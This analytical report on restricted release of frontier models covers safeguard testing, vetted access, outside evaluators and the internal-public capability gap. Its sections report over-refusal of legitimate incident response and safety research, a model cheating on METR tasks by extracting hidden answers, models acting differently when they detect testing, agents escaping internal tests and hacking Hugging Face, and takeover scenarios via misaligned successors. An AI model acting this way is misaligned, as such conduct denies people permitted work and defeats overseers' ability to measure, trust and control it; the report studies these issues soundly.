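Much of the evidence that Fable's safeguards work comes from people who tried to defeat them. Before launch, outsiders who were offered rewards for finding flaws in the cyber safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours looking. Anthropic says they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, made some progress towards one in a short test. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none of the requests. Anthropic says government testers at CAISI also considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

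These tests measure how well the classifiers block requests, but a blocked attacker may switch to another model. Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.8 in CAISI's test of exploit writing, so in June an attacker whom Fable's classifiers blocked lost a real advantage. That advantage shrank as open models such as GLM-5.3, which attackers can run without any classifier, caught up.

Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores low on capability if widely available tools, including weaker models, could do the same thing. The scale also covers how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

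Some attackers can switch models more easily than others. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) writes that state-sponsored hackers banned by AI companies moved to models they run themselves, but does not say how many did so. If this is typical, hosted safeguards mainly stop people who lack the hardware or skill to run their own models. Commey makes the same assumption about opportunistic misusers in the model.

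In biology, Anthropic's case rests on what its models can do. In one test, which used unpublished candidates for gene therapy, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as capable of helping to make known chemical or biological weapons. It judges that the model falls short of its threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

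That last judgement is about states and organised groups. The same advice might help a lone novice much less, because a novice would also need a laboratory and the skill to work in it. Well-resourced groups are harder to stop with a classifier because they know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic therefore blocks whole fields such as virology, even though most people who ask about them are harmless. The policy makes sense if the model offers help that these groups can't get elsewhere, but the evidence for that comes mainly from the company's own assessments.

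### When safeguards block an investigation

In July, the AI platform Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to investigate. They wanted to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

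Hugging Face started its analysis with frontier models sold by other companies. The work required sending these models large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It did not name the providers in this disclosure, but in a later report quoted by Fortune (2026), it said that Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work".

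Hugging Face reports no harm from the switch. With AI, it did in hours what would usually take days, and because it ran the model itself, the attacker's data and any exposed credentials stayed in its own systems. It advises other defenders to have their own capable model tested and ready before an attack. It says that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The incident is poor evidence of what criminals can do with open models, because OpenAI later said that its models had driven the intrusion.

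Other companies might have found the same refusals much more damaging. Bianco points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it had the expertise to switch models at short notice. A typical security team lacks that expertise, and if its model refuses to unpack malware or explain an exploit, an analyst has to do the work by hand while the attack continues. Bianco calls this burden the "safety penalty". He thinks it was acceptable when frontier models were far better than open ones, but is harder to justify now that the gap has narrowed. He recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse, which would also give outsiders better evidence than a few well-known cases.

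### Why biology is different

Blocking probably hinders defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Security teams often need the same help as attackers, and need it immediately. They may have to write an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, or give a model the attacker's code to find out what it did. Researchers who develop vaccines and treatments sometimes need dangerous knowledge too. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. But this work takes months or years, so waiting two weeks for approval does much less damage than it would during a break-in. Many of these researchers also work for universities or companies whose identity and purpose an AI developer can check.

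A new vaccine takes much longer to deliver than a software patch, because it has to go through trials and production and then reach people one at a time. If attackers and defenders received a powerful biology model on the same day, the attackers might have much longer to use it before a defence was in place. It is harder to tell whether attackers could use an open model instead, because the tests of GLM-5.2 on sensitive biology did not check whether its answers were right.

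In biology, safeguards hinder medical research more than biodefence. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 helped its own protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. It also reports that in a later test with Mythos 5.1, nearly half of the designed proteins bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. Anthropic has an interest in impressive results, although two outside organisations did the laboratory tests for the Mythos 5.1 result. If other researchers could do nearly as well, keeping them to weaker models would delay useful drugs, even if it barely affected biodefence.

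Anthropic defends launching Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked by arguing that this let everyone else use the model immediately. It says that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

### Vetted access as a remedy

Classifiers make so many mistakes partly because they have no information about who sent a request. A vetted access programme adds that information. If vetting in the earlier illustration kept out nine of every ten people who would send a dangerous request, only 100 of 10 million requests from approved users would be dangerous. The high threshold would miss ten of them, as many as the medium threshold misses among unvetted users, but it would block about 10,000 legitimate requests instead of 100,000.

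Anthropic's first programme of this kind for security work adjusted safeguards only on its Opus and Sonnet models. Since October, the programme has had three tiers, all including Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals with paid plans | Two days |
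| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None set |

This is far broader than Project Glasswing. Volunteer maintainers and independent researchers can now apply for the first tier with a government photo ID and a description of their work. Approval can be fast. Under the earlier version of the programme, Claude blocked one researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter for security professionals.

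Even a two-day wait is too long for a company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday and has never applied. The attacker at Hugging Face spread through several internal systems over a single weekend. Vetting therefore helps mainly those who apply before they need access. Even after approval, the company's administrator often has to switch the access on, and customers who use Mythos through another cloud provider wait about five more business days. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some work that an approved user's tier allows.

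The stricter tiers leave out more people. Freelance penetration testers who apply as individuals can get only Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing. If a small testing firm has no recognised accreditation, recent credit for a published flaw or similar proof, it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access. Anthropic also does not yet approve security products whose customers can give the model their own instructions.

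Some organisations may fail verification for reasons they can't fix with better paperwork. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but they can exclude a legitimate defender because of where it operates or whom it serves.

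A defender's existing tools can also be an obstacle. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a support thread for the coding tool Cursor, a user doing defensive work learned that only enterprise teams could join the programme through Cursor. Participants must also normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. A company investigating a theft of credentials may not want to send them to any outside provider, and vetting the company doesn't remove that concern. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

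Vetted access for biology is at an earlier stage. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists, developed with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations. By November, Anthropic had expanded the programme and was inviting biomedical research organisations to apply. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to chosen institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A biologist at a university without such an agreement has to work with these safeguards, even if the research is harmless.

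## Whether outside safety research falls behind

AI safety researchers study whether models behave as intended and try to correct them when they don't. Many work for the companies that build the models. Others work at universities, nonprofit organisations and government institutes, where they can check a developer's claims without a stake in its products. If restriction keeps the best models from these outside researchers, it may slow work meant to make later models safe. The size of the slowdown depends largely on what the researchers want the models for.

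### Using a model and studying it

A researcher can use a frontier model to write code, run experiments and summarise papers. An ordinary paid account is enough for this, as long as the safeguards don't interfere.

Studying the model itself often requires deeper access. Testing whether a model can learn to hide an ability may require fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Explaining why it gave an answer may require access to its internals (its weights and the activity they produce). Measuring how much it could help an attacker requires a version without safeguards, because otherwise the test partly measures the classifiers. Researchers also want the raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers, which companies seldom show customers in full.

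Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, called these different "access styles". They warned that giving safety organisations too little access could delay their research, and thought companies were making access decisions in an ad hoc and opaque way. They wanted each company to publish its procedure, including the conditions for granting or withdrawing access.

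General release helps people who use a model more than people who study it. Anyone can pay to use Fable 5.2, but its weights are not for sale. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, outsiders could have tested how it responds to prompts, which is a large part of safety research. They would still have needed a special arrangement to fine-tune it or examine its internals.

Such arrangements are hard to negotiate because developers want to protect their designs and evaluators want to protect their test questions, which are much less useful once a developer has seen them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluation can't work well until it protects both.

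### Five ways to fall behind

The most serious obstacle is non-release, when a model exists but outsiders can't buy access to it. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners for the software they maintain, so a safety nonprofit couldn't qualify through excellent security. In late June, with Fable 5 offline and GPT-5.6 open to about 20 companies, almost no outside safety group could use the strongest models for its own research. Some researchers feared that developers would never release a stronger generation to the public. So far they have been wrong, since Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are all public.

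Even models that go on sale may arrive late. Interconnects estimated that Fable 5 reached the public at least two months after Anthropic finished training it. Two months matter little if models improve slowly. But if the speed-up that the best model gives a researcher doubles every D months, an outsider whose model is L months behind works at 2^(−L/D) times an insider's speed.

| Time for the speed-up to double | Outsider's speed, three months behind | Outsider's speed, six months behind |
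|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 84% of an insider's | 71% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |

Some forecasts imply a far larger loss. In one scenario from the AI Futures model, which projects how AI will speed up its own development, insiders do software research at 84 times the normal pace in February 2029, while outsiders with three-month-old models work at about 9 times the normal pace. Even if the forecast is right, the gap in safety research would probably be smaller, because much of that research is not software work and would speed up less for everyone.

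Safeguards are the third obstacle. Safety researchers write about attacks, deception and model training, all of which a classifier can flag as misuse. Vetting does little to help many of them, because the verification programmes described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) are for cybersecurity and biomedical research, which leaves out a team that studies how language models learn.

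Cost has become less of a problem in 2026. An experiment that generates 100 million output tokens would have cost $12,500 with Mythos Preview, at the price partners paid after their free credits, and $5,000 with Fable 5. It costs $4,000 with Fable 5.2. A small team can afford that, but perhaps not hundreds of AI agents working around the clock, which a developer can run for only the cost of computing. Donors could cover high prices but can't do much about rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send.

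The last obstacle is that outsiders are less able to draw out a model's abilities. A developer's engineers can fine-tune a model for their own tasks, and they know which instructions and surrounding software suit it. Outsiders can make up for some of this disadvantage, as Semgrep did by building its own system around GPT-5.5. This is probably the least serious of the five obstacles for people who only use a model, but it is much worse for people who study one, because their experiments often consist of fine-tuning it.

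### What outside researchers have reported

Most of the evidence about these obstacles is testimony. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes about them, wrote in Interconnects on the day Fable 5 came out that he could not trust it in his own field. He objected to its hidden safeguard on building frontier models. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, he praised the quick change but thought it had not fully restored trust.

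Other researchers described their experience in a public online discussion that summer. One works on AI control, which looks for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it can't be trusted. Experiments in this field often have one model attempt sabotage while another watches, so the requests resemble real attacks. The researcher said that cyber safeguards had become a huge problem for the team's work, even on the weaker Opus 4.8, and that Fable refused a wider range of requests. A strategy researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit, reported being blocked fairly often over about five days of using Fable, even though the work involved nothing more technical than reviewing documents and thinking through arguments.

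Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly working against their developers to pursue unintended goals), had no version of Fable without the classifiers for AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had not commented publicly on its access to Fable. But one of its employees said that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research.

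Not everyone had trouble. One participant called Fable unusable for research that touched on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, even with toy models. Another had by then put about two million tokens of work on small language models through Fable without being blocked. The first participant then conceded that they had given up quickly and remembered more refusals than had happened. They had also stopped using Fable for fear that it was secretly sabotaging the requests it accepted, so the hidden safeguard discouraged some research even where it may never have been active.

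These accounts show that the safeguards interrupted real safety work. They are poor evidence of how often this happened, because people whose requests were refused had more reason to speak up, and because the accounts date from Fable's first weeks, before Anthropic narrowed the filters.

### What evaluators receive

Groups that test models at a developer's invitation get much more access than ordinary researchers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, so at least one outside group was not behind during that period.

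In June OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, both in its final form and in a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, so even generous access did not produce a clear measurement.

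METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving and that the company had shared the incidents. METR would worry more if a later model seemed to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a test shortly before release can't rule this out, because ruling it out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

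METR had to rely on goodwill for access, but companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give evaluation teams adequate access. This includes, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Companies must also consider the security risk of granting that access. The words "where appropriate" leave them a good deal of discretion, and the promise doesn't help researchers who just want to use the model.

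#### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should start much earlier, because a model can do damage inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. It adds that risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model, and that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out well before any final version existed for outsiders to test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the example is a good one.

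Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

By then, METR had been working at Anthropic for two months, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. METR accepted free use of the models but no payment.

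Access to Anthropic's private risk report changed what the public learned. The public version, released in August, estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up but described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for disagreeing with Anthropic about the threshold.

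However, other researchers can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and describe most of what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. But safety researchers elsewhere can't build on data they have never seen, so embedding evaluators gives them little more to work with.

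The arrangement is also new and depends on the company's consent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this work over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is less independent than a nonprofit that declines payment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that such evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would remove the dependence on consent.

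### Britain's testers in September 2026

A government can also stop outside testing that a developer was willing to allow. Since 2023 the leading companies had voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without this step. It was the first time the company had left the institute out, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to a set of American organisations and promised to work with the US government on admitting more, including international partners.

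The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies", as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The official's explanation included no criticism of the institute's security or competence.

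Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to the institute.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the policy, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that testing before release would continue. He was "very confident" of access to the latest models, but thought a country that relies on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan (2026) writes in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Testing resumed, and the technical document for Mythos 5.2, released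 on 9 November, has a section on the institute's tests, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The interruption lasted about six weeks, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1. It is hard to tell how much harm it did. The institute could still test public models once they were on sale, and American officials could also test the new ones. But different testers find different problems. Before Fable 5's launch, for example, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak that other outside testers had not found. Such a warning is most useful before release, when the developer can still act on it easily.

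The institute was about as trusted as an outside group can be, and it still lost access because of its nationality. This also weakens a common defence of restricted release, that developers can always make an exception for trusted safety groups.

### How much outsiders can do without the newest model

Much safety research doesn't need a frontier model. People who try to explain how neural networks work often use GPT-2 or even smaller models, because they can train and take apart a small model many times. Researchers who need something stronger can download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, if they have the hardware, and fine-tune it or remove its safeguards. No company's access rules affect this work, but the models researchers can download are some months behind the frontier, roughly four to seven on cyber tasks.

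Developers also employ many safety researchers, who can use the newest models with few obstacles. Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn. It argues that outsiders are still useful because detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and one specialist group can apply what it learns at several companies. An outsider can also review secret material and publish only a conclusion, which the public has more reason to believe than the company's own word. Disagreements like METR's with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold would be lost if all the checking took place in-house.

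A developer can give outside safety research groups access to a model without releasing it to everyone. If the outsiders are far fewer than the employees who already have access, and the company monitors them as closely, they add little risk of theft or misuse. Admitting even three to five well-chosen groups might preserve most of the benefit of outside research. But the right groups may not get in, because the company chooses them and has some reason to prefer evaluators who cause it little trouble. Small teams with unusual ideas, whose value is hard to see in advance, would probably be left out.

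This answer is fairly strong for evaluation, where a few competent teams may be enough, but weaker for research in general, which benefits from many people trying different things.

### Whether findings on weaker models carry over

Research on older or open models is a good replacement for research on the newest ones only if the results still hold for them, and there are some signs that results about behaviour may not. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, reports that the rate at which models showed awareness of being tested was 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Removing that awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour rarer. Reassuring test results from a model that seldom notices it is being tested are therefore weak evidence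 about how a model that often notices will behave.

The same problem makes newer models hard to judge even with access. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found that models released after Mythos 5 behaved better in certain tests. They disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models knowing they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Apollo Research argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals to settle such questions, because a model that can tell a test from real use may act safely only in the test. Studying GLM-5.2 doesn't give researchers that access to Mythos.

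GPT-5.6's record rate of cheating points the same way. Anyone who had estimated it from earlier models would have guessed too low.

Neither Hobbhahn nor METR set out to test how well findings carry over from one generation of models to the next, so their evidence is only suggestive. A direct test would repeat the same experiment on several generations and count how often the conclusion changed. Methods may well stay useful for longer than findings about a model's behaviour. For example, a technique for monitoring one model with another could work on the next generation after some adjustment, even if the behaviour it is meant to detect has changed. But only people with access to the new model can test whether it does.

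### How much research was lost

None of the testimony from 2026 includes an estimate of how much research restriction delayed. In 2024 Kembery and Reed described evidence on the risks and benefits of different kinds of access as "generally lacking", and the accounts since then mostly add examples. Mosk could estimate what Mythos Preview did for software companies because they publish the flaws they fix each month. Safety research has no comparable record. Counting papers would give minor and major results equal weight and miss projects that nobody started.

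The best-known estimate of what insiders gained comes from a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four, The Decoder reports. Anthropic thinks this is somewhat high, and METR has found that developers tend to overestimate such gains. Outsiders also had strong models, so they lost only the difference between Mythos Preview and the best commercially available model.

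If that difference were 30%, an illustrative figure, a team that waited the nine weeks from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5 would have lost a little under three weeks of work. That loss is real but modest, and it would grow if waits became longer or each new model brought a larger speed-up. A team that wanted to study Mythos Preview itself lost all nine weeks, and it may still be waiting, because Fable 5's release did not give it the weights or a version without safeguards.

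Safety groups could collect better data fairly easily. They could record which requests a model refuses, as Bianco recommends to security teams. Once they have access, they could repeat the blocked tasks to see how much faster the work goes and whether the conclusions change.

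## The gap between internal and public models

Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, fifteen weeks before ordinary customers got a model of this class, Fable 5. During those weeks, staff could use Mythos for their own research, including research on the next model.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from late June 2026, argues that safety measures that delay public releases may do harm by widening the gap between internal and public models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already raised concerns about internal use, arguing that testing before sale suits products like cars and toys, where the main risk is to the buyer, but is not enough for AI models.

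### Why the decision to release may come too late

The essay describes two disasters, one in which an AI takes power to pursue goals that no human has, and one in which it takes power for one person or a small group. A repeating cycle could lead to either. A company puts a new model to work internally, where employees use it and it can do AI research by itself. This research produces a more capable model, which the company releases. If the new model is able and inclined to take over, it does; otherwise, the company puts it to work internally and the cycle repeats.

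Although the takeover in this story follows a public release, the essay argues that testing each model before release and holding it back until it passes would be too late, because the released model's goals depend on the model that did the research behind it. If that earlier model was misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend, it would have been in a strong position to pass them on. Its successor might then behave well in every test, outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back, or escape from the company's computers. Competition would also push the company to release such a useful model.

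The essay takes an example from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, company and government leaders defer to the successor. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, years after anyone could have prevented it.

Delaying a release doesn't limit the research a model does internally, and the essay argues that it has downsides of its own. Society has less time to understand new abilities before the next ones arrive, and fewer people share the power that the best models bring. Outsiders also can't use those models for safety research or to help people reason and coordinate better. Giving a model to selected partners, as Project Glasswing did, probably misses most of the benefits of public release. The essay therefore recommends that a company delay public release only if it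 also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it recommends that companies release each one before using it for that research.

The takeover argument depends on a prediction that a future model will pass hidden goals to its successor without anyone noticing. METR and Anthropic agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But the essay's simpler point, that limiting a model's release does not limit its internal use, doesn't depend on that prediction. However, the June order on Fable 5 did partly limit internal use, because it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

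It is less clear that releasing a model would make its internal use safer. Outsiders would have to notice a problem and then get the company to act. Problems can come to light quickly. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the government acted on Amazon's report of a way past its safeguards. However, a prompt that gets past a classifier is easy to demonstrate, while a hidden goal may not show up in ordinary use.

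### What the essay concedes

*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that withholding a model can reduce misuse, but it considers the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-class models quite low and argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. For the first models that could really help someone cause a catastrophe, the essay expects a delay to reduce risk in the short term. It considers the effect over one to five years unclear, because a public release also shows people the dangers and lets more defenders prepare. In the longer term, it expects delay to do more harm than good if the worst weapons will come from technologies that later AI invents, because society would then depend more on having adapted well to AI in general than on particular defences.

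The essay also describes the best case for the opposite policy. Developers could delay every release enough that public models never advanced the frontier, which would keep defenders as far ahead of attackers as possible. According to the essay, this might be the best strategy against misuse in the near and medium term. But it would be expensive and take discipline to maintain, and if it broke down, the public would face several generations of progress at once.

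The essay calls help for competitors "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Other developers can use a released model for their own research or train on its outputs, which brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the leading developer's lead. The author guesses that the benefits of release are still larger, and suggests that safeguards could block frontier AI research, as Fable's do. But those safeguards also interrupt some of the safety researchers the author wants to help, which is a drawback by the essay's own standards.

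Finally, the essay concedes that delaying public releases might be a political step towards limiting internal use or development. It adds that people who support delay for that reason should say so openly.

### Laws that apply at release

The essay raises the same concern about several laws. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act adds the same requirement at the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets further requirements for models trained with more than 10^25 operations that companies want to offer in the EU. Such rules widen the gap if they delay release without restricting internal use. But the essay doesn't estimate how long any of them delays a release, and a company that writes its report while finishing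 training may lose no time.

European law may also reach further than the essay assumes. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models a company never releases. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, Toh (2026) wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

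The essay raises the concern that making developers liable for serious harm would also delay only public release, because internal use does not cause harm directly. Events the following month weakened that argument. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how models from both companies escaped internal tests and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face. Liability for such damage would give developers a reason to be careful even with models they have not released.

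### Measuring the gap at Anthropic

To measure the gap, outsiders need test scores for models that only insiders can use. METR obtained some of these scores during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, and its November report includes a chart with several unreleased models alongside public ones.

The chart uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a general index used in some of the estimates of how far open models lag. AECI uses the same method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's analysis of the company's published scores. A point has no meaning by itself, but past progress gives a sense of its size. Anthropic's best models improved by about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend.

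Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses METR's chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The internal model was ahead by about 5 points on average. Accounting for the weeks when Fable 5 was offline raises the average to 5.4, and another set of assumptions lowers it to 4.5.

Dividing the gap by the yearly rate of progress converts it from points to years. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user's notes on the same chart, gives METR's recent trend as 29 points a year. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.3 points a year.

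| Gap | Points | Time at the recent rate | Time at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinton's average | 5 | 2.1 months | 3.9 months |
| Average with Fable's suspension | 5.4 | 2.2 months | 4.2 months |
| Brinton's lowest average | 4.5 | 1.9 months | 3.5 months |
| Two internal models dated the same as public ones | 1.6–1.7 | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |

The last row comes from dprkay, who thinks those two internal models were probably other versions of the public models released at the same time. The gap therefore seems to widen when staff first get a new generation and narrow when the public gets a version of it, so the average can be about two months even though the public waited fifteen weeks for a Mythos-class model.

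The rate of progress is uncertain too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the earlier rate was 15.3 points a year, a five-point gap would represent between six weeks and three and a half months of progress across that wider range.

Brinton's figure may be higher than Anthropic's usual gap, because the period begins with the arrival of Mythos, an unusually large jump. The figure also covers only one company, and nobody has published similar scores for OpenAI's or Google's internal models.

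The choice of index also matters. In the spring, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index (AECI) but roughly on trend on Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index includes more programming and agentic tasks. Those skills matter most for building the next model, so AECI is a reasonable measure for the essay's argument, though it may overstate what an ordinary customer was missing.

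In other ways the five points understate the difference. METR dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, but some employees may have had it sooner. The public version passes certain requests to weaker models, including requests for help with building frontier models. Insiders can also run many more copies of a model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users.

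The chart also supports the essay's claim that the public sees less when companies hold models back. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading fails once the internal models are included. In this case, the gap kept outsiders from seeing some of the best evidence that progress had sped up.

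### A fixed lag when progress speeds up

If public models always trail internal ones by the same number of months, the capability gap grows with the rate of progress. A two-month lag equaled about 2.5 points at the earlier rate and 4.8 at the recent one. If the rate doubled again, the same lag would equal nearly 10 points.

Whether the rate will keep rising depends on what raised it. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

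*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that began in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speedup, since they were not good enough then, so Anthropic's could be the same one-time improvement arriving late. If so, a fixed lag between internal and public models means a larger gap in capability than it did in early 2025, but that gap needn't keep growing.

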